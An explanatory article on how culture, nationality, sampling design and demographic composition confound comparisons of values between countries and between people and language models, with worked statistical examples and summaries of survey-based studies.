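# How Culture and Nationality Confound Comparisons of Human Values and AI Values

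## What does it mean for culture to confound a comparison of values?

Social scientists compare values, the goals and principles people consider important in life, by asking different groups the same questions. Large surveys compare countries, other studies compare a profession with the general public, and newer research compares people with language models, which are AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt. Culture confounds such a comparison when the groups differ in culture as well as in the characteristic being studied, because culture may then explain a gap in values that researchers attribute to that characteristic.

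Suppose a survey finds that AI researchers value tradition less than the public does, but the researchers come from many countries and the public sample comes only from Cyprus. Differences between countries can be large enough to produce this gap, even if profession plays no part. The World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, has asked people how much they resemble someone to whom tradition is important, on a scale from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). The data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) reports a mean of 2.20 among 998 people in Cyprus, in *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021), and a mean of 3.93 among 1,801 people in the Netherlands, in *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021). If most of the researchers were Dutch, their average could differ from the Cypriot public's by about 1.7 points even if working in AI were unrelated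 to people's values.

A confound is a factor that differs between the groups being compared and could itself cause a difference that is attributed to something else. Both conditions must hold. For example, the researchers may be taller than the public, but height has no plausible effect on respect for tradition, so it does not confound the comparison.

### Culture, nationality, residence and language

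"Culture" often refers to several things that do not always coincide. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) describes culture as a way of life that the members of a society learn and pass on between generations. Nationality here means citizenship. Country of residence is where a respondent lives now, which may differ from their country of citizenship, birth or upbringing. Language is also distinct from country, since countries can share a language or have several.

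A national survey's rules determine whether it would include an engineer who grew up in Iran, holds a Canadian passport, lives in Zurich and speaks only Persian and English. The World Values Survey covers adults who have lived in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, but national teams apply this rule differently. In the 2017 to 2022 round, the Russian survey included migrants and temporary residents, whereas the New Zealand survey drew its sample from the electoral roll, which lists citizens and permanent residents. The European Social Survey also covers residents regardless of nationality or language. However, according to its record in the Swiss data archive, its 2018 Swiss sample included only residents who spoke German, French or Italian, which would have excluded the engineer.

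Differences in values can also come from demographic composition, the mix of ages, education levels, religions and other characteristics in a sample. Suppose the team replaces its Cypriot sample with members of the public from the same countries as the researchers. Country no longer differs between the groups, but the researchers probably still have more education. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, counts education, age, gender and occupation among the shared experiences that shape what people consider important. Standardisation, which reweights samples to the same demographic composition, can remove these differences. The team needs to treat education as a confound if it wants to know whether AI work changes people's values, but not if it only wants to know how the people who build AI differ from everyone else, because their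 education is part of that difference.

Wealth, age structure and religion can also confound comparisons between countries. The problem is stranger when comparing people with a language model, because a model has no country of residence, age or upbringing. The result therefore depends heavily on the reference population, the people whose answers are compared with the model's, and on how the researcher words the prompt.

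### The value surveys

The World Values Survey began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Its topics include national identity, trust in others, confidence in institutions, support for democracy, immigration and gender equality, according to the Policy Institute at King's, which is running the British part of the current round. Wave 7 reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories from 2017 to 2022, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, published by the German social science institute GESIS. Wave 8 started in January 2024, and fieldwork is planned through 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research at the University of Michigan.

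For wave 7, the World Values Survey asked most national teams for an effective sample of at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. Large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil needed 1,500. The effective sample size adjusts for the precision lost by using a complex sampling design. Each team had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks. Most countries used face-to-face interviews, but the Netherlands collected answers online and the United States online and by telephone, so the survey method also varied by country.

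The Integrated Values Surveys combine data from the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which grew out of it. Tao and colleagues used 393,536 responses from this combined dataset, collected in 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022.

The European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002 and samples residents aged 15 and over. Its sampling rules require teams to select people at random at every stage, and forbid them to use quotas or replace people who refuse. Its threshold for translation is lower, at 5 per cent of the population, according to the *ESS6 sampling guidelines*. Every round covers politics, immigration, religion, trust and wellbeing, and includes 21 questions that Schwartz designed to measure values directly.

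### Schwartz's basic values

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. By this definition, obedience is a value because it can matter at work, at school and in the family, whereas an opinion about a particular law is an attitude. Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements that every society faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups.

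The ten values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Some are easy to confuse. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with personally, while universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Tradition means accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion, while conformity means restraining impulses that would upset others or break social rules. People have to rank these values because pursuing one can get in the way of another. For example, people almost everywhere face conflicts between tradition and hedonism (Schwartz, 2022).

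The European Social Survey measures the ten values with a version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in two sentences, and respondents judge how much that person is like them. In the survey's *ESS1 source supplementary questionnaires*, the item on tradition begins "Tradition is important to him" and adds that he tries to follow the customs of his religion or family. The six answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". In the 2002 results in ARK's *European Social Survey*, an online archive from Northern Ireland, 21 per cent chose the first answer, 29 per cent the second and 3 per cent the last. With this format, respondents don't have to rate abstract words, which Schwartz found that people with little schooling struggled to do.

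### From ten questions to a map

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel instead use answers to ten World Values Survey questions to place each country on a cultural map with two axes. Tao and colleagues give the wording of all ten questions, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by axis.

| Axis | Question | Possible answers | Answer at the survival or traditional end |
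|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or self-expression | Happiness | 1 to 4 | Not happy |
| | Trust in most people | Two options | One must be very careful |
| | Signing a petition | Has, might, never would | Never would |
| | Homosexuality | 1 to 10 | Never justifiable |
| | Aims for the country | Two of four | Order and stable prices |
| Traditional or secular-rational | Importance of God | 1 to 10 | Very important |
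| | Abortion | 1 to 10 | Never justifiable |
| | National pride | 1 to 4 | Very proud |
| | More respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Good |
| | Qualities children should learn | Up to five from a list | Obedience and religious faith |

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map using the survey association's published procedure. They first standardised the answers, so that a ten-point question would not outweigh a four-point one merely because its numbers are larger. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most among respondents, then a second that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. They rotated the two axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them. This gave each respondent two scores, which they converted to the units of the published map. The horizontal position is 1.81 times the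 first score plus 0.38, and the vertical position is 1.61 times the second score minus 0.01. A country's point is its respondents' average position in each survey year, averaged over the years.

In this reconstruction the two axes capture 39 per cent of the variation in the ten answers, so the map discards much of what distinguishes respondents. It is better at distinguishing countries. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, report that two such dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions about basic values. They describe traditional societies as stressing religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Societies near the survival end put economic and physical security first and show less trust and less tolerance of outsiders, while those near the self-expression end give more weight to wellbeing and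 quality of life.

Schwartz doubts that the question about national aims measures basic values. It asks what the country should pursue, which is only indirect evidence of what a person wants, and the answers change with the economy. Schwartz cites a 1999 experiment in which Clarke and colleagues replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". When unemployment was high, the jobs version produced more materialists, people who put economic and physical security first. When inflation was high, the prices version produced more. Two countries could therefore differ on this question because one of them had high inflation in the year of the survey.

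The map also shows confounding between countries. Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries are much richer than South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, so wealth and cultural heritage overlap. Inglehart and Welzel tried to separate the two statistically. On the survival and self-expression axis, economic factors alone explained 76 per cent of the variation between societies, cultural heritage alone explained 53 per cent, and both together explained 79 per cent. Heritage could therefore account for anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent of the variation, depending on how much of the overlap one assigns to wealth. They divided the overlap equally and admitted that this was very crude. Surveying more people in each country would not have helped, because the overlap comes from which countries are rich.

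### Putting a survey to a language model

Researchers have adapted these questionnaires to language models in much the same way each time, in four steps.

1. They choose the items. Tao and colleagues used the ten map questions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 opinion questions from wave 7 and dropped those that call for actual experience, among others. Some items need rewording. In France an interviewer asks "How proud are you to be French?", but Tao and colleagues had to ask the model how proud it was to be "your nationality", which it does not have.

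2. They write a prompt around each item. Tao and colleagues opened with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and told the model to reply with a number or option and no reasons. In a second version they added a country label, an instruction to answer as a person born and living in a named country.

3. They collect repeated answers. Tao and colleagues used ten wordings of the opening sentence for most of their models, replacing "average human being" with "typical person" or "world citizen", for example. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used thirty wordings in three tones of voice, and also put one fixed prompt to each model ten times to see how far chance alone moved the answer. Liu and colleagues instead had the model write out a percentage for every answer option.

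4. They compute a distance from human answers. Tao and colleagues placed each model on the cultural map, using the weights from the human data, and measured the straight-line distance to each country. Liu and colleagues computed an alignment score, a number stating how close a model's answers are to those of a group, from whole distributions of answers.

The alignment score measures how closely a model's answers match those of a country's respondents, with 1 meaning identical distributions. Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of respondents choose options one to four on a question, and that the model gives 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving answers by an average of half a step along the scale, which is called the Wasserstein distance. The largest possible move on a four-point scale is three steps, so the score for this question is 1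 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. The model's score for the country is the average over all questions.

The spread of answers measures different things in a country and in a model. When a thousand people in a country answer a question, the spread reflects disagreement among them, but when one model answers thirty versions of a prompt, the spread reflects its sensitivity to wording.

### Four explanations for a gap

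Suppose the team in the invented survey also puts the tradition item to a language model, whose answers give tradition as little importance as the researchers' do. Four explanations could account for either gap, alone or in combination.

The groups may really differ in their values. The researchers would then give tradition less weight in their lives than comparable members of the public do. For the model, a difference in values could be at most a stable tendency to produce text that favours other considerations over tradition.

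The gap may exist because the researchers differ from the public sample in country, age and education. The model's values may look unusual compared with those of Cypriots but ordinary compared with those of the Dutch.

People may also use the answer scale differently. Some have a response style, such as a habit of choosing the extremes whatever the question. Others judge themselves against their neighbours, so the same churchgoer might tick "a little like me" in a devout village but "very much like me" in a secular city. Researchers can safely compare average scores only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group.

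Finally, prompting affects only the model, though translation and interview method raise similar problems for people. A different opening sentence, language or country label in the prompt might have moved the model's answer closer to the public's. These influences can also hide a real difference in values, for example if the group that cares less about tradition also tends to agree with whatever description it reads.

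## How far does a country stand for a culture?

The average Dutch and Cypriot answers on tradition differ by about 1.7 points on a six-point scale, but that gap alone isn't enough to tell how many Dutch people care more about tradition than the typical Cypriot does. Researchers who use country as a stand-in for culture need to know how much of the variation in values is between countries, and whether grouping people by something else, such as language or religion, would explain more of it.

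### How much variation lies between countries

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation between individuals that lies between countries rather than within them:

intraclass correlation = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that country averages on the tradition question have a variance of 0.2, and that answers within a typical country have a variance of 1.8 around that country's average. The intraclass correlation is the variance between countries divided by the total variance, which is 0.2/2.0, or 0.10. It would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if everyone within each country gave the same answer but the country averages differed.

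*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examines how much of the variation in individuals' values is explained by country, using three datasets that measure values differently. The first contains Schwartz Value Survey answers from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The second contains Portrait Values Questionnaire answers from 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries. The third contains World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. Country explained on average only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation between individuals in this study, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018).

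Having three datasets helps because the World Values Survey data avoid the problems with the other two. Samples of students and teachers may make countries look more alike than they are, because students and teachers are educated everywhere. The European data leave out the world's largest gaps between countries. Sampling only similar countries lowers the intraclass correlation, because it shrinks the differences between countries but not the differences within them.

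Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people agree on value priorities more than they disagree, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values about making one's own choices, being close to others and being competent ranked high everywhere, with little disagreement. Only conformity showed the pattern expected of a value that people share within a country but not across countries. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles and reference-group effects as explanations for these results.

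The intraclass correlation measures only how much countries differ, so a low one does not show that culture has little influence on people. If every society taught its children to help their families, culture could be the whole reason that people value helpfulness, and the intraclass correlation would still be close to zero.

The figure also depends heavily on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) calculated it for 243 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, using 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. Differences between countries did not outweigh differences within them in any domain.

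The choice of questionnaire can affect how close a language model seems to a country. Three of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map concern God, homosexuality and abortion, which belong to the domains where countries differ most. A model may therefore seem far from many countries on that map but close to most of them on Schwartz's ten values.

Hanel and colleagues suggest that abstract values vary less than opinions on specific issues partly because people can hold the same value but connect it with different behaviour. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered, and the typical examples differed between countries. In a second study, 677 participants could match examples to the right values even when only people from another country had given those examples. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier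 research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less, a difference that questions about equality in general would not have revealed.

### The case for nations

In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend nations as units for studying culture, even though nationality explains only a small share of the variation between individuals. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to look at. Averaging many people's answers cancels random noise and leaves the nation's central tendency. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that keeps individuals and subcultures in orbit around that tendency.

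Their evidence comes from the World Values Survey. When they averaged people's answers by town or by region, the nation accounted for most of the variation between those averages. They also plotted groups within five large countries, and the groups clustered by nation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, along with a range of demographic categories, explained almost nothing beyond what nations explained.

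Averaging explains some of this. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variation in a value lies between nations, 3 per cent between towns in the same nation and 87 per cent between people in the same town. Averaging the answers of 25 people in each town divides the variation between people by 25, from 87 to about 3.5. The share between nations then rises from 10 per cent to 10/(10 + 3 + 3.5), or about 61 per cent.

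The result still depends on how much towns differ. If towns within a nation differed as much as nations do, with 10 per cent of the variation at each level, nations would account for only about 43 per cent of the differences between town averages. Nations actually accounted for most of the variation, which is evidence that towns in the same country have much in common.

The weaker part of the argument is the description of individual variation as noise. Some of the variation is noise, since people misread questions or answer carelessly. If noise made up half of the within-country variance, removing it would raise an intraclass correlation of 0.10 to 0.10/0.55, or 0.18. But the other half would be real disagreement, such as that between a churchgoer and an atheist on the same street, and averaging within a country removes that too.

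### Reliable averages and overlapping people

Both findings can be true of the same data. Take an intraclass correlation of 0.10 and a survey of 1,000 people in each country. The reliability of the country averages is the share of the variation among them that reflects real differences between countries, rather than chance in who ended up in the sample. For *n* respondents and an intraclass correlation of ρ, it is

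reliability = *n*ρ ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 100 ÷ 100.9 = 0.99

So the survey can rank countries with almost no random error. With only ten respondents per country, the reliability would be 0.53. The formula assumes random sampling, so it doesn't account for the bias in a survey that consistently misses the same kinds of people.

Two countries whose averages differ by two between-country standard deviations are far apart. If country averages follow a bell curve, only about one pair in six differs by more. With the total variance set to 1, the between-country standard deviation is √0.10, or 0.316, so the gap is 0.632. The difference between two people drawn at random, one from each country, has a standard deviation of √(0.9 + 0.9), or 1.34. The gap is 0.47 of that, so the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher only about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two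 averages were equal.

The table repeats the calculation for the lowest share in Hanel and colleagues' range and for the share that Palikot, Haas and Kryś found for sexuality. The calculation assumes that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both countries.

| Intraclass correlation | Reliability of averages, 1,000 people per country | Overlap between the two countries' distributions | How often the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
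|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 89% | 58% |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 74% | 68% |
| 0.31 | 0.998 | 50% | 83% |

Real survey answers overlap similarly. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 60 countries in pairs, using wave 6 of the World Values Survey. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in ten thousand. Yet the two countries' distributions overlapped by 80 per cent. Even for the most different pair, India and Libya, the overlap was 42 per cent, and average trust was above the midpoint of the scale in both countries.

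With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, a researcher may be able to say with confidence that Cypriots value tradition more than the Dutch do on average, but cannot reliably infer that a particular Cypriot values it more than her Dutch colleague does. Knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their answer by only about 5 per cent.

A small intraclass correlation means that country barely helps to predict one person's values, but country can still produce the entire gap between two groups. Suppose the team compares 1,000 AI researchers from the lower-scoring country in the worked example with 1,000 members of the public from the higher-scoring one, and that profession has no effect on values. The two averages will still differ by the full 0.632, about fifteen times the standard error. Individual variation is nine times as large as country variation, but averaging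 over 1,000 people nearly cancels it and leaves the country difference intact.

A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a pattern among country averages also holds among individuals. If richer countries are less religious, it doesn't follow that richer people within each country are less religious. Patterns among individuals can also change direction between countries. In the research on Turkey that Hanel and colleagues cite, people who valued equality more were slightly less likely to support gender equality, whereas in most other European countries they were more likely to.

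Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, trace much of the confusion to two research traditions with different aims. Cross-cultural psychologists mainly study how culture shapes individual minds. Researchers in the tradition of Geert Hofstede, who compared countries on a few broad dimensions, study differences between societies. Fischer and Schwartz's result is mostly about how well country predicts an individual's values, while the result from Akaliyski and colleagues is mostly about whether societies have distinct central tendencies.

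A country's average can also misdescribe its people. If half of them answer 1 on the tradition question and half answer 6, the average is 3.5, the same as if half had answered 3 and half 4. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) objects to describing a culture by its average member for this kind of reason. Using two rounds of the European Social Survey, it instead describes each country by how many of its people held particular value priorities.

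The amount of disagreement within a country also changes over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* measured how far individuals' answers lay from their country's average and found that disagreement grew in some countries and shrank in others, with no general trend. A single intraclass correlation doesn't show these changes because it pools the spread within all countries into one number.

### Language, religion and cultural distance

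Language is an obvious alternative to nationality for grouping people by culture. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* divided 144,857 workers into 31 major language groups, which explained 7 to 17 per cent of the variation in their values. There is no agreed threshold for saying that culture "determines" something, so the study used personality as a benchmark, reasoning that few people think culture determines it. Language groups explained 3 to 12 per cent of the variation in personality, which was not significantly different from the result for values. These figures suggest that most of the variation in values remains within groups when people are grouped by language instead of nationality. They don't show that language explains more of the variation than nationality does, because the participants and questionnaires differed from those in Fischer and Schwartz's study.

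Religion is harder to separate from the nation. Akaliyski and colleagues found that religious groups add little once nation is already in the analysis, but religion could still be one of the reasons that nations differ. If nearly everyone in a country shares a religion, this test counts the religion's contribution as the nation's. Wealth and cultural heritage overlap in a similar way in Inglehart and Welzel's data. There are also far more nations than major religions, and a finer grouping nearly always captures more variation.

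Another option is to measure how much two groups' answers differ, instead of asking which category people belong to. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) did this with the cultural fixation index. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, they adapted it from a measure in population genetics that compares how common gene variants are in different populations. The cultural version replaces gene variants with cultural traits, in practice survey answers.

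The genetic formula is easy to apply to a yes-or-no question. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another say that divorce is acceptable. If we pool two equal samples, 60 per cent say yes, and the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. The chance of disagreement is 0.32 within the first country and 0.48 within the second, an average of 0.40. The index is the proportion by which disagreement is lower within countries than in the pool, which here is (0.48 − 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.17. If the figures were 60 and 50 per cent, it would be only 0.01. For a single yes-or-no question, the index equals the between-country share of the variance, so it is closely related to the intraclass correlation.

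Researchers often use a country's cultural distance from the United States to judge how WEIRD a sample is, meaning how close it is to the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most research participants. In *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?*, for instance, the United States scores 0 on a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1. Muthukrishna and colleagues based their index of cultural distance on the 2005 and 2010 waves of the World Values Survey, according to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, which recalculated it with data up to the 2017 wave. Such scores are convenient but don't show direction, so two countries with the same score can be very far from each other.

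The index can compare any two groups, not only nations. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study of four pastoralist ethnic groups in Kenya, in which groups that were more culturally distant cooperated less. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021) applied the index to religion in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*. They found that people who shared a religion and a similar level of commitment to it were culturally closer than people who did not, even across borders, although nation remained the stronger predictor. Religion therefore seems to have some influence of its own, which a purely national comparison would miss.

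*Machine Learning Culture* trained classifiers to tell people from two countries apart by their answers. Across 59 comparisons with the United States, the classifiers identified the right country 95.5 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy tended to be higher for countries further from the United States on the cultural fixation index, with a correlation of 0.76.

A classifier can often identify a person's country even when people from different countries overlap heavily on each value, because small differences add up over many questions. In the worked example with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the best possible guess from one answer would identify the right country about 63 per cent of the time. With 25 unrelated questions of the same kind, the figure would be 95 per cent. Real questions are related, so a classifier would need more of them to reach that accuracy. Overlap on each value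 therefore does not prove that nationality is only weakly related to a person's answers as a whole.

But a classifier can use any difference between two national surveys, including translation and response styles, so high accuracy does not prove that the trace is cultural. Some of the distances in *Machine Learning Culture* are surprising. Spain and Sweden were among the countries closest to China, and Malaysia was among the most distant.

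### Why nations are not independent evidence

Researchers often try to explain why countries differ, which is difficult because countries borrow from their neighbours and inherit from common ancestors. A researcher might plot wealth against self-expression values for 60 countries and treat each point as a separate piece of evidence. But Spanish colonisers brought their language and religion to much of Latin America, so a pattern that repeats across a dozen countries there may have a single historical origin.

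Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, distinguish two reasons why countries are not statistically independent. Nearby countries exchange ideas and tend to have similar environments. Zambia and Tanzania, for example, both have rugged terrain, which researchers have used to explain part of the similarity in their economic development. Countries with a common ancestry can also be similar even when they are far apart. Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs, which they inherited from the same Polynesian population over 1,000 years ago.

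The team measured ancestry by placing the world's languages on a family tree and calculating how closely related the languages of each pair of countries are, weighted by number of speakers. Proximity and ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between nations in wealth and values. Ancestry explained roughly half of the variation on the cultural map's traditional axis and 80 per cent on its survival axis.

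The team then simulated data for 236 nations in which two characteristics followed geography but had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression should find a relationship by chance in about 5 per cent of such datasets. When both characteristics followed geography strongly, it found a relationship in up to 77 per cent of them. When they followed ancestry instead, the figure was 36 per cent.

Common remedies did little to reduce false positives. When the data had strong geographic patterns, the false positive rate stayed above 50 per cent after controlling for latitude and was 35 per cent after controlling for continent, because countries on the same continent still resemble their neighbours to different degrees. Models that let the similarity between countries depend on the distance between them lowered the rate to 23 per cent and could still detect real relationships. For patterns of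 shared ancestry, models that let similarity depend on linguistic relatedness removed the excess false positives entirely.

Among 50 highly cited papers on cultural values, only 8 per cent included even one analysis that controlled for these connections, compared with 42 per cent of 50 papers on economic development. Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published relationships, six on values and six on economic development, with such controls. The evidence no longer ruled out a correlation of zero for two of the relationships on values and four of those on development. The team mostly tested simple versions of each relationship, without the original papers' other controls, and says the results are not enough to reject those papers' claims.

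The problem affects explanations more than descriptions. A researcher can report that the Netherlands and Cyprus differ on the tradition question without correcting for ancestry. But ancestry needs to be considered if the researcher finds that a language model's alignment scores are higher for richer countries and infers that wealth is the reason. Many rich countries are neighbours or speak related languages, so scores for 60 countries may provide far fewer than 60 independent tests.

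Researchers disagree about how to correct for this non-independence. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) argues against applying the same control by default and uses simulations to show that doing so can remove bias, improve precision, change nothing, reduce precision or introduce new bias. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Protestant heritage encourages self-expression values. Many historically Protestant countries speak Germanic languages, so a control for linguistic relatedness could remove much of the effect the researcher is looking for. Plamen Akaliyski had made a similar case earlier in a commentary on the 2023 paper. In *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations*, Claessens and colleagues answered that the commentary misread their argument in places and overstated the dangers. Neither side defends the usual practice of treating nations as independent without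 checking. Before choosing a control, a researcher has to decide whether shared ancestry is a rival explanation for the pattern or part of how the supposed cause works.

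## How much of a national difference comes from who was sampled?

Two national samples can differ in their average values only because they contain different mixes of people. If graduates everywhere care more about making their own choices, a country with more graduates in its sample will seem more independent-minded, even if its graduates and non-graduates answer just as their counterparts abroad do. Standardisation can remove this gap, but whether to remove it depends on why the samples differ and what the researcher wants to know.

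### Standardisation in a worked example

Suppose a survey asks people in two countries to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is to make their own choices. In both countries, graduates average 7 and everyone else averages 5, but the first country's sample contains three times as many graduates.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the sample | 60% | 20% |
| Raw average | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 | 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4 |
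| Average if 40% were graduates | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 |

The raw gap of 0.8 points comes entirely from education, so it disappears when the researcher weights both samples to have the same share of graduates. Each person's weight is the share their group should have divided by the share it has in the sample. In the first country, graduates get a weight of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and non-graduates get 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the second country, the weights are 2 for graduates and 0.75 for non-graduates.

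This is easy with one characteristic, but with fifteen, most combinations of age, income, religion and so on contain very few people. Researchers therefore often use inverse propensity weighting instead. They pool the national samples and estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with their characteristics lives in their country. They then weight each person by one divided by this probability.

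If both samples in the example have 1,000 people, the pool contains 800 graduates, 600 of them from the first country, so a graduate there has a propensity score of 0.75 and a weight of 1.33. The pool also contains 1,200 non-graduates, 400 of them from the first country, so a non-graduate there has a score of one third and a weight of 3. Each non-graduate counts 2.25 times as much as a graduate, as before, and the weighted sample again has 40 per cent graduates.

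Standardisation usually reduces a gap but doesn't eliminate it. If the first country's graduates averaged 7.5 and its other people 5.5, the raw gap would be 1.3 points. Standardisation would reduce it to 0.5, and the other 0.8 would be due to education.

The result can also depend on the composition the researcher chooses. Suppose graduates average 8 in the first country and 7 in the second, while non-graduates average 5 in both. The standardised gap is 0.2 points if both samples have 20 per cent graduates, but 0.6 points if they have 60 per cent. Each figure is correct for populations with that share of graduates.

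### When adjusting for education removes a real difference

The figures in the table could have several causes. Perhaps 40 per cent of people in both countries are graduates, but the first survey sampled too many of them and the second too few. In that case, 6.2 and 5.4 are both wrong, and the researcher should reweight each sample to match its country's census.

But if 60 per cent of people in the first country and 20 per cent in the second really are graduates, then 6.2 and 5.4 are the true national averages, and the typical resident of the first country does care more about making their own choices. The standardised figure of 5.8 estimates what the averages would be if the two populations were equally educated.

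If the first country built many universities, and studying there led people to value their own choices more, then education is part of how the country shapes its people's values. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of growing up there should not control for education, because doing so would remove that effect. But if the country instead attracted graduates from abroad who already held these values, education would be a confound, and the researcher should control for it.

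The survey answers could be identical in these two cases, so no statistical test on them can show which adjustment is right. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* (Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath, 2022) proposes making the assumptions explicit in a causal model and provides simple graphical criteria for choosing the analysis. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. If the schools shape values, one arrow runs from country to education and another from education to values. If graduates moved to the country, the first arrow runs from education to country instead. An arrow straight from country to values can represent influences that don't pass through education.

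If country affects education, researchers have to say which effect of country they want to estimate. The total effect includes the part that runs through schooling, while controlling for education leaves only the direct effect. Both are worth studying, but a paper that reports the direct effect as "the effect of culture" understates that effect if schools are part of the culture.

Miu, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Research methods*, warn against the common habit of including as many predictors as possible, because causal connections between them can obscure or magnify the relationship of interest. Their causal diagram of how people in Pemba, Zanzibar, acquire ecological knowledge assumes that boys and girls learn different things because they take part in different activities and have different access to schooling. If that is right, a comparison of boys and girls with the same activities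 and schooling would find no difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that growing up as a girl in Pemba has no effect on what one learns.

Leaving out a control can also mislead. If the second country's graduates averaged 7.4 and its non-graduates 5.4, both groups would be 0.4 points above their counterparts in the first country. The second country's overall average would still be 0.4 points lower, at 5.8 against 6.2, because it has so few graduates. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

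### Do demographics explain which countries resemble language models?

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used inverse propensity weighting to compare people with language models. They took 47 questions about values and opinions from round 11 of the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They also recorded 15 demographic variables, including education, income, religion and time spent online.

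The ten language models came from OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. One Mistral model counts as two of the ten because it ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question twenty times in English, without a country label, and used the most common answer. They left out eight questions that at least one model refused all twenty times, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions.

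They then calculated an alignment score for every pairing of a respondent with a model. On each question it is

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

If a person chooses 2 on a six-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A person's overall score is the average across questions, and a group's score is the average across its members.

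Liu and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, but this score compares a model with one person at a time, so disagreement within a country lowers the country's score. If the model and everyone in a country answer 3, the score is 1. If half the people instead answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is still 3, but the score falls to 0.67 because everyone's answer is two points from the model's.

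The average score ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' repeated answers, these averages shifted considerably, but the differences between groups of people stayed stable. They therefore focused on how far each group's score was above or below a model's overall average, and averaged this difference across the ten models.

People with more education had higher alignment scores, with a noticeable jump between master's and doctoral degrees. People who felt most comfortable about their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Less religious people scored higher than more religious people, and Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Women scored about 0.01 higher than men.

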